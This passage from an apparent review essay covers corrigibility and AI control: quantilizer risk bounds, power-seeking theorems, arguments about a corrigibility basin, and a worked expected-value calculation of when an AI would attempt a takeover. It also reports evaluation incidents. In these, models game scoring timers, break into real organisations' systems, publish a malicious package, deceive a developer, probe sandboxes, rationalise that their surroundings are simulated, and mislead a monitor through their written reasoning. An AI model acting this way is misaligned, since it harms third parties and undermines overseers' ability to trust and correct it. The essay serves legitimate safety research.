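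Suppose a fraction *s* of people's ordinary attempts at a task succeed, and the quantilizer can recognize which ones will. To succeed nearly every time, it needs a q of about *s*. Its risk of catastrophe is then at most the ordinary risk divided by *s*. If one ordinary attempt in a million is catastrophic, the bounds are as follows:

| Ordinary attempts that succeed | q needed | Highest possible risk |
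|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| One in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | No useful limit |

A quantilizer is therefore useful and demonstrably safe only at tasks where people succeed far more often than they cause catastrophes. Making coffee is such a task, but finding a cure that no one has found before may not be.

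A developer could lower q from 0.01 to 0.00001 gradually. Each halving gives better results and doubles a risk that still looks small, but ten halvings raise the bound on that risk from 0.0001 to about 0.1. Wider use adds to the danger even if q stays the same, because the small risk in each decision accumulates.

Impact penalties are more directly vulnerable to a capable agent. In the earlier example, the lowest measured impact among 1,000 plans was about 1.8, while the true impact was 5. If the agent can search a million such plans, the lowest measured impact falls to about 0.1, but the true impact is still 5. Aspiration-based agents fare better in one respect, because a more accurate model of the world helps them hit their targets, though only for the quantities they measure.

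Agents that ask for help depend on a mentor who can still judge the case. In the off-switch example, the agent stopped deferring once the person was wrong more than a third of the time. People may make few mistakes about household chores but many about a plan that combines several sciences they don't know. A pessimistic agent would keep asking, but the mentor would no longer know the answer. Max Harms makes the same point about corrigible agents, observing that a preschooler can't really check an adult's plans, even if the adult sincerely wants to be corrected.

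*Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026), by Peter McCluskey, answers that the preschooler would do no better by trying to write down good values for the adult. A corrigible AI would explain the consequences of each choice, so people could rely on it as they rely on an honest car mechanic whose reasoning they don't follow. People would also become more capable with its help.

The comparison works only if people can tell that the adviser is honest. A driver can check a mechanic's advice by measuring fuel consumption afterwards, but people may not get a second chance after following bad advice about a very powerful AI. McCluskey suggests looking for evidence inside the system instead, but concedes that people might habitually approve whatever it proposes. Decisions too urgent for consultation are a harder problem. Harms gives roughly a 25% chance that people will need an AI too fast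 and complex for a team of wise operators to verify.

### Decision rules that tend toward power

Greater capability matters more if agents tend to use it to gain power. Turner and Tadepalli examine this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, using Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so twice as many of these objectives lead a maximizer to stay alive as to die.

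The argument doesn't require the agent to maximize its objective. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever an objective makes the rule favour the first set, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes it favour the second. If *n* such swaps always produce different objectives, then among all the rearrangements of any objective's utilities, at least *n* times as many favour the second set as favour the first. An agent with more power can reach more outcomes, so more of these rearrangements usually favour gaining power than giving it up.

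"Most objectives" here means most rearrangements of the same utilities. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces each objective, and developers don't choose objectives by rearranging utilities. It also doesn't apply to a rule that always turns left, since rearranging the utilities can't change that choice. However, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, because people want general-purpose systems that they can direct to many tasks.

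Their result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, but a safer base distribution can prevent retargeting. Suppose the options that would greatly increase an agent's power have a combined base probability of one in a million. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer takes one of them at most one time in 10,000, whatever its objective, so rearranging its utilities cannot make it favour them. Once q falls below two in a million, a quantilizer with certain objectives would take one of them more than half the time. The pressure to lower q can therefore also restore the tendency to seek power.

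### Whether a nearly corrigible agent corrects itself

If limits weaken as an agent becomes more capable, people will have to keep repairing the agent, which is easier if it helps. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that a corrigible agent might help. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of what people want tends to preserve the distortion. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation.

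Christiano concludes that developers only have to get close enough to a corrigible design. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back toward the middle. Researchers call this region of nearly corrigible designs a basin of attraction.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen compares developers to engineers who have to build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only on a lake. They soon find and fix the leaks. After that, they learn nothing more from the tests and have to work out from theory how storms, salt and rust will affect the ship.

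The same may happen with a nearly corrigible AI. Suppose it has 100 flaws, 80 of which appear in tests, and each round of repairs removes half of the visible ones. After seven rounds, less than one visible flaw remains on average, but all 20 hidden ones are still there. The system will look almost perfect, and further testing of the same kind won't improve it.

For an AI, the storm comes after it has worked on many large research projects, learned from them, thought about its own motives and helped to redesign itself. Gillen describes several flaws that might appear only then:

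- The AI may have a desire that it never considers until it has the means to satisfy it.
- It may behave well out of habit, then examine the habit and decide that it doesn't endorse it.
- It may seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks that overseer knows more than it does. This stops happening once it knows more about everything.

Christiano's argument suggests that the AI would report such flaws. Gillen replies that before the change, the AI, much like its developers, can only guess how it will think later. After the change, it may no longer want to help. Developers could also make a problem harder to find by training the AI on examples of the bad behaviour they noticed. The AI would then stop showing that behaviour in tests, but the cause may remain.

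A commenter asks why the AI couldn't go through a middle stage in which it notices its motives changing and still wants to tell someone. People who lose their religion, for instance, often go through years of narrower doubts first. Gillen accepts that some changes could be gradual enough for this, such as the AI's growing sense that it knows more than its overseer. But he expects many others to happen quickly once the AI turns its attention to them.

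Gillen considers this approach almost certain to fail, after trying to list the flaws that could pass every available test. He acknowledges that a deliberate search may turn up many implausible flaws, though it may also miss flaws nobody can imagine. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that passing tests puts a system in the basin, but the list is weak support for near certainty that the approach will fail. McCluskey adds that the argument counts against alignment methods in general and doesn't show that any alternative to corrigibility is safer.

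### Motives that needn't withstand extreme optimization

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs values that would give good results even if optimized without limit. He does so in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems strange motives that will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, take over or otherwise go rogue.

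Such a refusal concerns actions rather than long-term outcomes, so it only has to work in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets and can tolerate more error. Similarly, an image classifier may be reliable enough to use even if it recognizes cats in a way that people would find bizarre. By contrast, an agent that pursues a long-term goal without limit seeks out the cases where the goal is wrong.

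Carlsmith distinguishes four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the rogue action itself. Suppose the permitted option is worth 10 to it, while a takeover is worth 20 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. With an 80% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of −4, so the AI won't try. If it becomes capable enough to have a 99% chance, the expected value rises to 18.8. Fear of failure is then no longer enough to stop it, and it will attempt a takeover unless its aversion to doing so outweighs the 8.8 it expects to gain over the permitted option.

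That aversion has to cover every route to power the AI can find. If each route independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of not being covered, an AI that considers 10 routes has about a 1% chance of finding one that isn't covered, while an AI that considers 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. His proposal also doesn't prevent an AI from faking good motives during training, and strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in unfamiliar situations.

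The catastrophe theorem covers only objectives that depend on outcomes, so it doesn't apply to motives of this kind. Marklund and colleagues point out that outcome-based objectives let developers reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. If developers avoided such objectives altogether, they would have to judge each of the AI's actions, which is harder when they don't know which ones lead to a cure.

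Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, which could help people make the next generation safe. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people. If developers have to do so with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

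## Rules that tell an agent to distrust its own conclusions, and how language models follow them

Carlsmith hopes to give AI systems an aversion to going rogue that is strong enough to outweigh anything they expect to gain by it. Many people have similar aversions and would refuse to steal for a good cause even if they couldn't say what would go wrong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, supports such refusals by arguing that people reach certain conclusions through faulty reasoning so often that reaching one is itself a sign of faulty reasoning.

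### Why people shouldn't seize power for the common good

Yudkowsky's main example is seizing power. The essay suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than those in charge, and then to serve themselves once in power. Someone with this tendency will feel that taking over would help everyone, whether or not it would. Yudkowsky describes such a person as running on "corrupted hardware" and proposes the rule that people shouldn't cheat to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when cheating would benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would answer that in their case it really would.

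Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 people would do good by taking over, and that all 100 know it. If 20% of the other 9,900 wrongly believe the same about themselves, 1,980 people are mistaken, compared with the 100 who are right. If a bad takeover does as much harm as a good one does good, a ban on all takeovers prevents harm about 20 times as great as the good it gives up.

The ban also requires the 100 people who are right to hold back. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often people make the mistake. If only one in 1,000 of the others did, about 10 people would be mistaken, and the ban would prevent ten times as much good as harm.

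A person who included these figures in their own calculation instead of following a rule would be calculating with the same brain, and would probably find a reason to count themselves among the 100. The rule avoids this by excluding the action before the calculation starts. Yudkowsky still considers this consequentialism, one level up, because the rule is there to produce better results. The rule is an informal, human version of the goal in the hard problem of corrigibility, which is to build an agent that keeps doubting itself after it has taken its doubts into account.

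Philosophers sometimes ask whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train to save five, and stipulate that the push is certain to work. Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human can be that certain, although an AI without the human weakness could be, and would be right to push. He then calls this reply a dodge, since people do sometimes face such choices. Any legal system, for example, accepts some wrongful convictions in order to convict the guilty.

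The rule also has to match the bias. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate how much their own gains harm others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to AIs with well-calibrated judgement. He argued that corruption by power is a specific human adaptation that wouldn't appear by itself in a well-designed AI. One reader objected that the people writing the AI's code would have the same weakness. Today's language models also learn from human writing and from rewards for completing tasks, and either can produce biases that nobody designed. The most noticeable bias in recent tests is a tendency to reach whatever conclusion lets the model continue its task.

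### What developers have written for their models

AI developers now write similar rules for language models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape. The main reason is that training is imprecise, so a model may have flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

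The document asks Claude to accept correction even when it is confident that resisting would be good, and even if it is right, because people can't yet check an AI's motives well enough to tell a justified exception from a mistake. Agents that defer only while they are uncertain stop deferring once they have learned enough, and this rule is meant to avoid that weakness. Anthropic accepts that the rule will sometimes lead to a worse result, just as Yudkowsky's rule does for the 100 people who are right.

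One passage of the constitution closely resembles the 2008 rule. If Claude is persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as a strong sign that somebody has manipulated it or that something has gone wrong with it. Another passage covers long autonomous tasks. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a boundary doesn't apply, and it is much better for Claude to report that a task is impossible than to get around a safeguard.

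OpenAI (2025) relies more on instructions. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a "chain of command". OpenAI later explained that this framework also covers instructions that leave out details, which a model has to fill in while controlling its side effects. The Spec calls for caution because models make mistakes. They can reduce the damage by limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving people the information to decide for themselves. The Spec also forbids models from adopting their own goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

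Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 that aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, so a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. It is meant for models from 2027 onward, so nobody can yet test how well they follow it.

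Suppose a model repairing a database can't finish by the approved method, but finds a colleague's password that would let it finish. All three documents would have the model stop and report the problem, but for different reasons. Anthropic's reason is that the model's confidence that using the password is harmless could come from a flaw it can't see. OpenAI's is that nobody with the authority to approve using the password has done so. Microsoft's is that a failed task is better than a loss of control, however good the model's judgement is.

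The differences matter more when the instructions don't mention passwords. A model that looks only for permission may then assume it has permission, while one told to distrust its own convenient conclusions has a reason to stop if it recognizes that the conclusion is convenient. Some people prefer OpenAI's approach, though, because a model that cares only about its instructions has no greater good to override people for.

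### Models that know they are cheating

A model can break a rule even though it can recognize the violation when asked about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 often exploited flaws in how tasks were scored, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, it answered no every time.

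Giving models an acceptable way to stop can reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

The fault in these tasks is fairly easy to see because the instructions and the tests conflict. A model has more trouble stopping when it must first notice that one of its own assumptions is wrong.

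### When a simulated attack reached real systems

Several Claude models faced this harder problem in 2026. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack. In four incidents, models broke into the systems of real organizations.

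Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had mostly described the internet as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that Anthropic had been wrong to make strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

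In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user on the target network would regularly install a software package that didn't exist yet. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. At one point it noted that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. After spending most of the session trying to register an account, it published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners run by security companies. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

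To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on real systems, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after choosing its plan, but in about 15% by action 250 of almost 1,900.

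In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Such revisions are a problem for any rule that tells an agent to act only above some level of confidence. In the earlier example, where a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent needs to be 99% sure. Mythos 5's confidence that the target was not real rose from 95% to about that level without any new evidence. In all the cases where it admitted some risk and was then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

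Stronger evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a line stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

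The model's reasoning also misled another AI system. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A supervisor who reads an agent's justifications can therefore make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) introduced newer monitors that can block an action before it happens. These reliably caught the behaviours when Anthropic tried them on the incidents.

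### Reminders, permission and a way out

To test whether a rule could have stopped Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start of a long task may have little influence by the end unless it is repeated. Rules that a model learns in training might last longer, but this experiment didn't test them separately.

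Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that a company with almost the same name as its fictional target was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized to do this, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that nobody had. Like o3, it could give the right answer when asked, but it almost never raised the question itself.

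Opus 4.7 engaged with the site in about two thirds of replays, whether or not it was given more evidence that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the reminder that works depends on which assumption is wrong, and a designer who doesn't know that in advance would have to cover both.

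The other two incidents began when the task became impossible. An internal research model lost its target because the test environment shut that machine down. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided the internet was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems. It stopped when it eventually recognized the name of a real company. However, when Anthropic replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never have stopped if it kept relying on the reasoning that had led it to continue.

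The model behaved very differently in another set of replays, where the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. It gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, after it had begun to consider whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to stop therefore seems to work best before the model has found another way to continue.

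The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, but between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. In terms of the earlier formula for when to stop, the designers had meant abstaining to carry no penalty, but this model had no way to abstain.

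### Newer models and simulated tests

Anthropic then built simulations of these situations and tested eight models in them. In one, a model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package or deceiving a person. In another, a model doing ordinary technical work could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

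| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but did much better on both tests, so restraint doesn't have to decline as capability grows. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the other runs, which suggests that models learn restraint for particular kinds of situations.

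An automated system ran these scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment. A more serious problem is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This behaviour fits a model that recognises simulations and may be safe elsewhere, but it also fits one that decides its surroundings are simulated because that is convenient, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

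Good test results can also mislead, because a model may behave well when it notices that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognizing the test.

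Even a test that no model could recognize would miss some rare failures. A model that passes all 150 runs could still plausibly fail on 2% of similar tasks. Testers also have to think of the situations in which a model might fail. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and it found no warning of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. Gillen illustrated this difficulty with a ship that engineers can test only on a lake.

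None of these tests let a model rewrite itself or design a successor, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a model would choose to keep its limits. They do provide some evidence about whether restraint survives further training by people. In a third scenario, a model could reach its goal only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table did so in any run, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.
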